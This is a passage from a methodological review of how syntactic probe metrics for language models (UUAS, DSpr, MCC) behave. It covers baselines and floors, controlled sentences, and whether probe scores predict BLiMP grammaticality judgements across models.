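Putting a structure into the data guarantees less than putting it into the vectors. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, for methods that rate how much each part of an input mattered to a model's decision. They build on earlier work with artificial pictures of birds, in which researchers could remove the wings and record how the model's output changed. That change counts as the correct rating for the wings, even if the model relies on the wrong feature. Similarly,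 a small language model trained on sentences from an invented grammar might fail to learn the grammar, and a low probe score would then be correct.

### Damage in small steps

A metric should give lower scores to worse answers across the whole range from entirely wrong to perfect. It fails if the score stays flat when answers get worse in a way that matters to the claim, or if the score drops sharply after a trivial change.

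The six-word chain makes this easy to try. Predictor Q had one wrong distance, 2.5 instead of 1 between words 3 and 4, and we can make that distance better or worse:

| Predicted distance, words 3 and 4 | UUAS | Correlation over all pairs | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 80% | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 4.5 | 80% | 0.75 | 3.5 |
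| 10 | 80% | 0.71 | 9 |

UUAS changes only once, when the distance passes 2 and a wrong link becomes shorter than the right one. The correlation drops each time the pair overtakes others in the ranking, and it stops at 0.71 once the pair is last. Only the sum of gaps, which the structural probe's loss is built on, keeps growing. (No arrangement of points in space could produce the last row, but the metrics accept any numbers.)

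On a real corpus, thousands of links cross the threshold at different points, so UUAS would fall more smoothly than it does here. It would still miss any damage below the threshold, which matters for claims about distances but not for claims about which words are linked.

Joshi and colleagues found a worse case when they removed factors one at a time from vectors that contained all ten. $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of factors left. MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one factor left, because it scores only the pairs it can match and leaves out the other nine factors. Their overview figure attributes this problem to DCI-D instead, but it follows directly from MCC's definition.

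### Changes that should not matter

A metric can also change when the property it is meant to measure has not. MCC should give a low score to an encoder that mixes all the factors in every number it outputs. Joshi and colleagues kept such an encoder fixed and made the factors more strongly correlated. MCC rose as high as 0.97, close to the score of an encoder that keeps the factors apart. When the factors are nearly identical, almost any mixture of them correlates with each one. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the more correlated dataset had produced a better representation, although only the data had changed.

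UUAS did well on a change that Vigneaux and colleagues made to GPT-2's vectors. Each processing step in GPT-2 first normalises the vectors it receives, so a researcher can train a probe on the vectors before or after normalisation. Most of this operation can't affect a structural probe. The probe subtracts one vector from another, which cancels any numbers added equally to both, and its matrix $B$ can absorb any fixed scaling. But normalisation also divides each word's vector by that word's own standard deviation, which no single matrix can imitate.

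Normalisation lowered the highest UUAS from 0.7755 to 0.7741. The average difference across the network was 0.005, and the difference exceeded 0.015 only in the deepest layers, where the lengths of the original vectors grow sharply. Normalisation barely affects the best score, but it may matter for claims about the last layers.

### Sample size

MCC's false score on noise shrinks as the sample grows. Without any real relationship, each correlation still varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. MCC picks the highest of many such correlations, so Joshi and colleagues estimate that its score for noise is at least roughly

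$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions in the vector. They advise against trusting MCC when $m/n$ is above 0.1. Interpretability studies often go well beyond this. A Llama model with 4,096 numbers per vector and a few hundred examples gives a ratio of around 10.

The ratio is only a rough guide because the formula depends on $m$ and $n$ separately. With 25 dimensions and 50 samples, the formula gives 0.36, and with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples it gives 0.11, although $m/n$ is 0.5 both times. Both values are far below the reported 0.83, so that figure probably depends on details of the set-up. It is safer to follow their other advice, which is to run the metric on a null encoder with the same dimensions and sample size as the real study and report the result.

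A structural probe scored on new sentences tends to underestimate what the vectors encode. With too few training sentences, it fits their peculiarities and misses links that the vectors encode. A score that keeps rising as the researcher adds training data is a sign of this problem.

The size of the test set also matters, particularly for a score on a subset of links. The *Wall Street Journal* test data that Vigneaux and colleagues used has 47,332 links, but only 23 connect a verb to an indirect object. If the links were independent, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points on the whole set and 16 points on the indirect objects. Links in the same sentence are not independent, so the real margins are probably wider. The margin for the researcher's long links would fall somewhere in between, and she should work it out before choosing how large a gap would prove her wrong.

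### Floors, ceilings and rescaling

Even a well-behaved metric gives a number that is hard to read without something to compare it to. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that some deliberately limited input allows, such as word order alone. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and rescaling turns a score into the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

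$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The best UUAS for the larger BERT in Hewitt and Manning's results was 82.5. With a ceiling of 100 and the untrained network as the floor, this becomes

$$\frac{82.5 - 59.8}{100 - 59.8} = 0.56$$

Linking every word to its neighbour scored 48.9, and with that as the floor, the same result becomes

$$\frac{82.5 - 48.9}{100 - 48.9} = 0.66$$

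Comparing the probe with the lower floor shows how much more of the tree it recovers than one could guess from word order. Comparing it with the higher floor gives a rough estimate of what training contributes. The estimate is rough because the untrained layer sat on top of ELMo's word vectors and was not an untrained copy of BERT. The higher floor also isn't strictly a floor, since an untrained network receives the whole sentence and not a limited part of it. Reporting both values, with their floors, is more informative than choosing one.

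The ceiling is also a choice, and 100 is probably too high because some sentences are ambiguous and some annotations are wrong. If the true ceiling were 95, the two results would rise to 0.64 and 0.73. Using 100 is the cautious option, because a ceiling that is too high can only lower the rescaled score.

Rescaling can make different metrics easier to compare. Layer 16 of the larger BERT had a UUAS of 81.7 and a DSpr of 0.87, which look quite far apart. If the same untrained network's score (0.73 for DSpr) is set to 0 and a perfect score to 1, they become 0.54 and 0.52. But rescaling can't determine which of two probes is better on the same data. If both probes have the same floor and ceiling on each metric, their order stays the same, so the reversal between UUAS and DSpr would remain.

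The fraction of headroom recovered is more useful across datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* reports probes on scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The raw $R^2$ was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors, which are the scores from simple inputs alone, were 0.60 and 0.13. The probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second, so most of the difference in raw $R^2$ came from the difference in floors.

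A probe can score below the floor. Researchers probed Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, for the state of the board. The floor here is 80%, the share of squares that a predictor gets right if it uses who placed each disc but leaves out the rule by which discs later change colour. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares got 74%, which rescales to −0.30. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom, so the first score was low because of the labels rather than the network or the metric.

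Headroom can disappear because the limited input already gives the answer, which raises the floor, or because the full input doesn't contain enough information, which lowers the ceiling. In parsing, a corpus of very short sentences would raise the floor, because most links join neighbouring words, and a corpus full of ambiguous sentences would lower the ceiling. The probe can't show much in either case, however good the model is.

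The conditional metric of Hewitt and colleagues has the same weakness. In the experiment with made-up scientific studies, the representation recovered 95% of the headroom both before and after the data became noisier. But the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the extra information that the representation provided fell from 0.58 to 0.31, a drop that could be mistaken for damage to the representation.

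A researcher can sometimes lower the baseline a probe has to beat by changing the test. For statements that compare the sizes of two numbers, a classifier that saw only the wording judged truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe had almost no room to do better. After training on the number statements, the same classifier scored only 49% on Spanish–English translations, while the probes reached 97%. The second test gives much more information about the model, even though the probes' score is no higher.

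### Controlled sentences

Ordinary text makes it hard to see why a probe misses a link between two words, because long links tend to occur in complex sentences with unusual words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* separates these influences with 80,000 sentences generated from small grammars. The study trained structural probes and Polar Probes on web text, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. It then checked whether the trees the probes predicted for the generated sentences linked the subject to its verb.

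The generator lengthened the link between subject and verb without adding another noun by putting adverbs between them, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth in the tree also affected accuracy. Word predictability made little difference in ordinary text. In the generated sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the model gave the verb a low probability and fell slightly when it gave the subject a low probability.

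In sentences such as *The mouse by the cat moves*, the probes made a different error and tended to link *moves* to both nouns. The tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra link displaced another, often the one between *by* and *cat*. Some of that error therefore comes from the metric, which scores only the tree.

Some controlled sentences are more revealing than others. In *The cat that the fox chases moves*, the inner subject *fox* is next to its verb, *chases*. A trained probe identified this link no more accurately than a baseline that used distances between the model's raw vectors, so these sentences can't show what the probe adds.

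The study names several possible causes of the drop in accuracy over distance. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. The model may store syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or may not represent the longer links accurately. A suitable prompt might also have produced better vectors. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's on the same vectors, so at least part of the drop is due to the structural probe itself.

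Training a probe on hand-built vectors that encode the trees of the same web sentences could narrow down the cause further. If this probe also missed links at a distance of three words, the training procedure would be at fault. If it found them all, the more likely cause would be the model or the way it stores syntax. The metric wouldn't explain much of the drop in either case, because a missing subject–verb link is a real error in the predicted tree.

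### Nonsense words

An older test, by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), changed the words in sentences but kept the syntax trees. They trained probes on normal text and tested them on sentences in which they had replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings. The parser's UUAS fell by 15.4 points, which shouldn't have happened if the probes read only syntax.

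Comparing the scores with a baseline changes how large the drop looks. The simplest baselines use only word positions, so their scores are the same on both sets of sentences. One of them builds a tree for each sentence length from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over it in DSpr fell 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from a baseline that links each word to the next. On UUAS, BERT kept a lead of 20.4 points over vectors that held only word identity and position. The percentage reductions in DSpr are large partly because the leads were small to begin with.

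The baselines are this strong partly because few undirected, unlabeled trees are possible. Five words can form only 125, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels of Universal Dependencies raises the number to just over a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not attribute the probes' lower scores on nonsense sentences to the language models. A probe trained on normal text can learn that dogs bark and that people eat food, but it can't use this knowledge when the words are meaningless. To test the models fairly, they would have had to train the probes on nonsense sentences too, and they didn't have enough invented words. The probes' training is probably the main cause, but the models could also have contributed, since they had not been trained on these words and may have represented them poorly.

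The results on controlled sentences seem to suggest the opposite. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* takes the small effect of predictability as a sign that probes should perform better on nonsense than on long links. But an unexpected word still has a meaning and typical neighbours that the model has learned, while an invented word has neither, so both results can be right.

### What an average hides

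UUAS counts every link equally, whether it attaches a subject, an article or a whole clause. Vigneaux and colleagues split the score by grammatical relation. Their undirected attachment score by label (UASL) is the share of a relation's true links in the corpus that the predicted trees contain. The probe doesn't have to predict the label. UUAS is the average of these scores, weighted by how often each relation occurs.

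The weights are very uneven. Four relations account for 41% of the links in the test data: those that attach prepositions, the objects of prepositions, articles and similar words, and nouns that modify other nouns. Adverbial clauses, as in *She left because it rained*, account for 0.8%. If one probe found every adverbial clause and another found none, but they did equally well otherwise, their UUAS would differ by 0.8 points, the same as the gap between layers 15 and 16 of the larger BERT.

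The probes did best on fixed expressions such as *as well as* and on passive auxiliaries, such as *was* in *was built*. They did worst on adverbial and loosely joined clauses. The distance between linked words probably explains the difference. Nine in ten links are at most two words long for passive auxiliaries, but up to 17 words long for adverbial clauses. Rarity doesn't explain it, because the two types are about equally common.

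Vigneaux and colleagues then tried to predict each relation's score from three properties: the average distance between the linked words (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that can act as the head. Together these properties explained 74% of the variation in scores for the smaller BERT. Relations with longer distances or more varied heads tended to have lower scores. The same pattern appeared in four other models, including GPT-J with 6 billion parameters.

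All five models had the same kind of probe, so this consistency could come from the models or the probes. In the network trained on shuffled sentences, however, distance had almost no effect, and fixed expressions went from among the easiest relations to among the hardest. The pattern therefore doesn't come from the treebank or the formula alone.

The averaging, however, is a property of the metric, and it can create differences between corpora. Suppose a probe recovers 90% of short links and 50% of long ones. Its UUAS is 82% on a corpus where a fifth of the links are long and 74% where two fifths are, even though the probe and the model are the same. A researcher who compares languages or types of text by UUAS alone could not tell that the difference comes from the proportion of long links.

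## Comparing a new metric with older ones and with model behaviour

A score for long links can give the expected results on random vectors and planted trees but still mislead on a real language model, where the researcher doesn't know the right answer. She can compare the score with other measurements instead. It should broadly agree with established metrics of the same structure and be largely independent of scores for other properties, such as word meaning. It should also predict something outside the probe, such as whether the model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Psychologists check questionnaires in the same ways, and call these properties convergent, discriminant and criterion validity, respectively.

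### Agreement with older metrics

If a new metric always ranks probes and models in the same order as UUAS, it adds nothing to what we know about the models, though it may take less compute.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* has a similar case, with a new probe rather than a new metric. The *orthogonal structural probe* replaces the matrix $B$ with a rotation and a scaling factor for each dimension, but its loss is nearly the same as the structural probe's. It used every dimension of each model's vectors, while the structural probe used 256. The two probes' UUAS still correlated strongly across 32 models, so reporting both adds little to reporting one. The head-word probe agreed less closely with the structural probe.

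When two metrics disagree, the first suspect is noise. Even two metrics of exactly the same thing can't correlate perfectly if each contains random error:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the correlations of each metric with itself on a second test of the same kind. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the highest correlation we can expect between the metrics is 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.7 would be close to this limit, but 0.3 would be far enough below it to need another explanation.

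A real disagreement between metrics needs an explanation, because without one readers can't tell whether the new metric measures something the older one misses or is faulty. The two losses explained the disagreement between UUAS and DSpr. In a more recent case, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and scored them in two ways. The first score counts how many sentences fall on the right side of a fixed threshold. The second counts how often the grammatical version of a sentence gets a higher value than the ungrammatical version. The probes generally did worse than the models' own sentence probabilities on the first score, but the probes on some of the larger models did better on the second.

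The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook, while the test sentences came from templates. This difference may have shifted the values of a whole test set to one side of the threshold, which would not affect comparisons within a pair. A claim that a model has a general boundary between good and bad sentences therefore requires the threshold score, but the pairwise score is enough to support the claim that the model can tell two versions of one sentence apart.

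### Independence from other properties

Some models have better vectors than others, and a probe for almost any property will do better on those models. UUAS could then predict grammatical behaviour even if syntax had little to do with it. To check for this, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* added a control probe, which predicts how far apart two words lie in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. For example, *cat* should be close to *dog* and far from *treaty*. The control uses only pairs with the same part of speech, to avoid picking up grammatical class. Its score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances.

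The study also checked that the control ignores context. For each of 500 words, it measured how much the word's vector varied across ten sentences written by GPT-4o. The probe's map reduced this variation to nearly zero. Some of that drop may only be a change of scale, since a map that shrinks all vectors also shrinks their variation.

Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so a grammaticality probe could look successful just by detecting improbable sentences. To test for this, Li and Kim reversed the relation in the training data by taking grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied only on probability should then have failed on new sentences. Average accuracy did not fall by more than 3.2 points in any of the 25 models.

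They also tried the probes on sentences that differed in plausibility, truth or how easy they are to picture. The probes succeeded in 11% of these cases, compared with 56% when they moved from one grammatical contrast to another. A probe succeeded if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 points and the difference was statistically significant. So the probes respond mostly to grammar, which is enough to support the claim that models have a distinct signal for grammaticality, but not the claim that the probes detect only that signal.

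In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared their grammar probe with sentence probabilities on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible. The probe did substantially worse, which is the result they wanted, because a probe for grammar should do badly at telling two grammatical sentences apart.

### Predicting grammatical judgements in 32 models

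The usual test of grammatical behaviour is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), its creators generated the sentences automatically and then had English speakers validate them. One pair is *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability:

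$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \mathbb{1}\{\log P(S_{\text{acc}}) > \log P(S_{\text{unacc}})\}$$

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* asked whether probe scores predict this accuracy. Of its 32 open models, 21, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Pythia, read text from left to right. Seven are relatives of BERT and four are versions of T5, which combines both designs. The study trained the three syntactic probes on Penn Treebank sentences, with trees from an automatic parser. It first subtracted each word's context-free vector, to reduce the influence of word meaning. For each model, it then ran the probes on the acceptable BLiMP sentences and fitted a straight line:

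$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score}$$

For the structural probe, the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.133, so a model with a UUAS ten points higher scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value was 0.117, which means chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 12% of the time. Adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the number of predictors, was 0.049. The orthogonal probe gave similar results (slope 0.127, p = 0.157), while the head-word probe's slope was 0.000 (p = 0.998). Adding the control to the regression lowered the structural probe's slope to 0.109.

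The study repeated the regressions for each of 13 grammatical phenomena. A selection:

| | Structural probe: slope | p | Adj. $R^2$ | Control probe: slope | p | Adj. $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Irregular forms | −0.046 | 1.0 | −0.029 | 0.287 | 0.009 | 0.299 |
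| Subject–verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 | −0.343 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Ellipsis | −0.421 | 0.106 | 0.181 | −0.134 | 1.0 | −0.018 |
| Island effects | 0.483 | 0.45 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The structural probe predicted only anaphor agreement, the choice between words like *themselves* and *herself*. The orthogonal probe also predicted it (p = 0.002), but the two probes are so similar that this adds little evidence. For subject–verb agreement, which should depend on the syntax tree, the slope was slightly negative.

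The control probe, which should not capture any syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular forms, such as *broke* versus *broken*. The study warns that any probe can correlate with some grammatical task, and suggests that the anaphor result is spurious too. One success among 13 phenomena is therefore weak evidence that syntax explains the behaviour.

That warning is fair, but the control's success may not be an accident. Knowing the past tense of *break* is knowledge about a single word, and the control reads single words. The number of tests doesn't easily explain the anaphor result either. The study corrected for 13 phenomena but not for three probes. Correcting for all 39 regressions would raise the structural probe's p-value to about 0.06 and the orthogonal probe's to about 0.006. However, these figures treat the models as independent, even though four are sizes of GPT-2 and another four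 are sizes of Pythia.

### One link and one judgement

Most links in a sentence have nothing to do with the word that distinguishes the pair, so the study also looked at single links. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, the verb has to agree with *prints*, so the critical link is between *prints* and *aggravate*. The study tested whether the model judged the pair correctly when the structural probe found this link.

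The study used four of BLiMP's hardest sets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions such as *what she saw*, where the question word belongs with a later verb. It counted a case as a match if the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed. In three of the four sets, only 40% to 60% of cases were matches for most models.

These match rates are close to what coin-tossing would give, but a match rate depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed, as well as on how closely they are related. If a probe finds 95% of the critical links and the model judges half the pairs correctly, the match rate must lie between 45% and 55%, however closely the two are related. If both succeed 90% of the time and are unrelated, they still match in 82% of cases. The models' success rates varied widely in these sets, so the low match rates are probably informative, but it would be better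 to compare how often the model is right when the probe finds the link with how often it is right when the probe doesn't.

A further test compared whole sentences within each model. If trees matter for the judgement, UUAS should be higher on pairs the model gets right. It was significantly higher for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so those in one set have similar trees, and UUAS may not vary enough within a set for the test to detect a difference.

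### How much the null result proves

The 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* are too few to support its conclusion that probing "does not at all predict" performance on such tests. The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between UUAS and BLiMP accuracy, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. A sample of this size can only detect correlations above about 0.35. If the true correlation were 0.28, an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 100 models.

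A narrow range of scores can also hide a relation. If the correlation were 0.6 across all possible models, it would be only about 0.29 in a sample with 40% of their spread in UUAS. The study mentions a similar problem for the head-word probe, where the models' BLiMP accuracies differed too little for anything to predict them. Combining different kinds of model could also obscure a relation. BERT-like models don't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the study used a substitute for them, which adds up the probability of each word given all the others.

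Still, a small sample doesn't seem to be obscuring a real relation, because the slopes of the regressions for single phenomena range from −0.42 for ellipsis to 0.48 for island effects. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in language models, found that models that do well on one part of BLiMP usually do well on the others. If UUAS captured a general grasp of syntax, it's hard to see why its slope would change sign from one phenomenon to another.

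UUAS may also be unrelated to BLiMP scores even if the probes work perfectly, because UUAS measures what the vectors encode, while BLiMP depends on what the model uses. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so that it was useless for the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway. But encoding and use are related in some cases. Belinkov also cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that the more easily a probe could extract a property, as measured by description length, the more the model's predictions tended to follow that property. Description length has therefore been found to be related to model behaviour, which UUAS so far has not, though the two were tested on different models and tasks.

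Using BLiMP accuracy to judge UUAS means judging one metric by another, so BLiMP accuracy needs a justification too. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) openly treats the link between minimal pairs and syntactic ability as an assumption. Graichen and colleagues point out that BLiMP covers only phenomena that minimal pairs can test and weights them equally, though they differ greatly in difficulty. For instance, models match or beat humans on ellipsis, but perhaps only because BLiMP tests a few easily spotted kinds of ellipsis.

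The regression weakens the claim that one can rank models by grammatical ability from their UUAS, and anyone who makes that claim now needs to provide evidence for it. The single-link results weaken the claim that finding a link in the vectors explains the model's choice of verb. Neither result is evidence against the claim that the vectors contain trees, and neither shows which of two probes recovers those trees better.

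### Probe scores against sentence probabilities

The structural probe tests for syntax trees and BLiMP tests for grammaticality, so a gap between their results isn't surprising. In July 2026, Li and Kim published a more direct comparison, in which they measured grammaticality with both a probe and the model's probabilities. Their simple probe averages the vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, then scores a new sentence by its position along the line between the two averages.

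On BLiMP's pairs, the probe's score minus the score from the model's probabilities ranged from −13.4 to +6.9 points across models. This difference tended to increase with model size (a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). Small models scored higher with probabilities, and some larger ones scored higher with the probe. On some BLiMP sets, the probe gave the higher score for nearly every model, while on others the probabilities did. Li and Kim call the two measures complementary and think that relying on probabilities alone may underestimate what a model represents.

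The choice of probe affects this comparison. Li and Kim used only the last layer, while Wang and colleagues picked the best layers and trained their probe on a larger set of 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On BLiMP, Wang and colleagues' probe did better than model probabilities.

The choice of metric matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues also tested their English-trained probes on Dutch minimal pairs, with two scores. Accuracy compares the two sentences of each pair, while AUROC compares every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one:

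| Dutch | AUROC, probabilities | AUROC, probe | Pair accuracy, probabilities | Pair accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The probe beats sentence probability in all four models by AUROC but trails it in all four by pair accuracy. This is probably because a sentence's probability depends heavily on how common its words are. That effect cancels out within a pair, where most of the words are the same, but not between the unrelated sentences that AUROC also compares. On Chinese pairs, the probe is ahead by both scores.

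These results weaken the claim that sentence probabilities are the final standard for what a model has learned about grammar. They don't show that the probe is a better standard, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and may detect information that the model never uses when it predicts words.

### Adding syntax by training

The 32 models differ in size, data and design all at once. A cleaner approach is to change how one model handles syntax and see whether both scores change. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026) came close to doing this in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*. They attached a side branch to two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The branch feeds information from an automatic parse of the input into each layer, and a trained gate controls how much gets through. They also gave both models the same amount of extra training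 on the same multiple-choice questions, but without trees.

| | Qwen: BLiMP | Qwen: CoLA | Llama: BLiMP | Llama: CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.58 | 59.71 | 79.95 | 53.57 |
| Extra training, no trees | 80.87 | 53.31 | 80.70 | 53.68 |
| Extra training with trees | 83.12 | 56.59 | 84.61 | 56.69 |

Training with the trees raised BLiMP accuracy by more than 4 points in both Qwen and Llama. UUAS also rose, mainly in the lower and upper layers. About half of the BLiMP gain in Qwen came from the extra training alone, but in Llama most of it came from the trees. The quality of the trees also mattered, since Qwen's BLiMP accuracy with randomised trees was 74.36, below that of the original model.

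This is better evidence that UUAS and grammatical behaviour can change together than a correlation between models would be. But the side branch supplies a parse of each sentence, so a probe that recovers more of the tree may only be recovering the parser's output. It would help to know the UUAS with randomised trees, which should fall along with BLiMP accuracy if the two are connected. Qwen's CoLA score also fell by 3 points while its BLiMP accuracy rose, so whether its grammar improved depends on the test.

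The study weakens any claim that UUAS is unrelated to behaviour. It is consistent with the regression on 32 models, because more syntax could improve a given model while other differences between models matter far more.

### Interventions

An intervention tests more directly whether a model uses what a probe finds. Researchers remove or alter the property in the vectors and check the output. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats this as a separate kind of probing, alongside training a classifier and testing behaviour. Interventions are still fairly rare; Graichen and colleagues found them in only 19% of studies.

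Some of these experiments have had clear results. Graichen and colleagues report that when researchers shifted Gemma 2B's internal values for a Spanish sentence towards those for an English one, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment suggesting that BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose the right verb form, as English grammar requires.

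Some results depend on the model. According to *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), changing the syntactic structure that a probe reads from BERT's vectors changed the output of the original BERT, but not that of a version trained further to answer questions. The second model may not use syntax, or it may rely on another copy of the syntactic information.

Removal is also rarely complete. Earlier work showed that a model can often relearn to use a supposedly erased property after further training. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues that this is the wrong test for interpretation, where we want to know whether the model uses the property without further training.

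Interventions could help choose between UUAS, which mostly favoured the parser, and DSpr, which favoured the structural probe. For each probe, one could remove the same number of the dimensions it uses from BERT's vectors and measure how much worse BERT gets at choosing verb forms. Removing the same number of random dimensions would show how much damage to expect from any removal. If removing the parser's dimensions did more damage than removing the structural probe's, and this held across languages and layers, UUAS would be the better guide to what BERT uses.

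The researcher's claim about long links concerns only what BERT encodes, so an intervention with no effect on the model's behaviour would not refute it or show that UUAS is the better guide to encoding. It would only keep her from claiming that the model relies on those links.

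## Separating results about the metric from results about the model

Hall Maudslay and colleagues asked researchers to make clear whether their results support conclusions about a model or about "a means of analysing one". The two are easy to confuse because every score depends on both the model and the probe. Two recent studies of the links that probes miss explain low scores differently. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* attributes them to the probe, concluding that long links "still challenge current probes", while Vigneaux and colleagues attribute them to the models, reading the lower scores for relations with varied heads as a measure of the "limitations (or at least difficulties) of abstraction in LLMs".

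### What each comparison can show

BERT stayed the same in the 2020 experiment, so the reversal between UUAS and DSpr could only be evidence about the probes and the metrics. To learn about models, a researcher has to change the model while keeping the probe, data, annotation scheme and metric the same. She also needs to know how the metric behaves, or she may mistake some other difference between the models, such as the number of dimensions in their vectors, for a difference in syntax.

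If the model and the method change together, the result supports neither kind of conclusion. Here are invented UUAS scores for two models and two probes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 70 | 75 |
| Parser | 80 | 85 |

Suppose a study reports only the structural probe's score on model A and the parser's score on model B. Readers will probably credit model B with the whole 15-point gap, although 10 of those points come from the change of probe. If the parser had scored 78 on B instead of 85, B would be better than A with the structural probe and worse with the parser. The study would still report only 70 for A and 78 for B, which looks like a clear win for B.

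### Hewitt and Manning's results

The main results in Hewitt and Manning use the same kind of probe, corpus and annotation scheme for several sets of vectors. The first four rows of the table are baselines, which contain information useful to a parser but should not be able to parse by themselves. The last two columns are for the separate depth probe. They give the share of sentences whose root it found and the correlation between true and predicted depths.

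| | UUAS | DSpr | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| Average of word vectors, nearer words weighted more | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
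| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The eight rows form 28 pairs, and UUAS and DSpr rank 27 of them in the same order. The only exception is the pair of layers 15 and 16 of BERT-large.

The trained models beat the baselines on both UUAS and DSpr, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which metric is used. ELMo's first layer, the lowest-scoring trained representation, is still 17.2 UUAS points and 0.10 DSpr above the best baseline, an untrained network. This is also the cleanest comparison in the table, because the untrained network has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer and starts from the same word vectors, so training is the only important difference. BERT's lead over the baselines is even larger, but part of it could come from BERT's different architecture.

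The three trained models also rank in the same order on both metrics, but the gaps are much smaller, at under 3 points of UUAS from each model to the next. The probes also differed in size, because Hewitt and Manning let the matrix be as large as the vectors allowed. This gives about 590,000 parameters for BERT-base and just over a million for BERT-large and ELMo. BERT-base beat ELMo with a smaller probe, while BERT-large beat BERT-base with a larger one. Probe size probably explains little of these gaps, since using more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gains. Still, the table is better evidence about these three models than about larger models in general.

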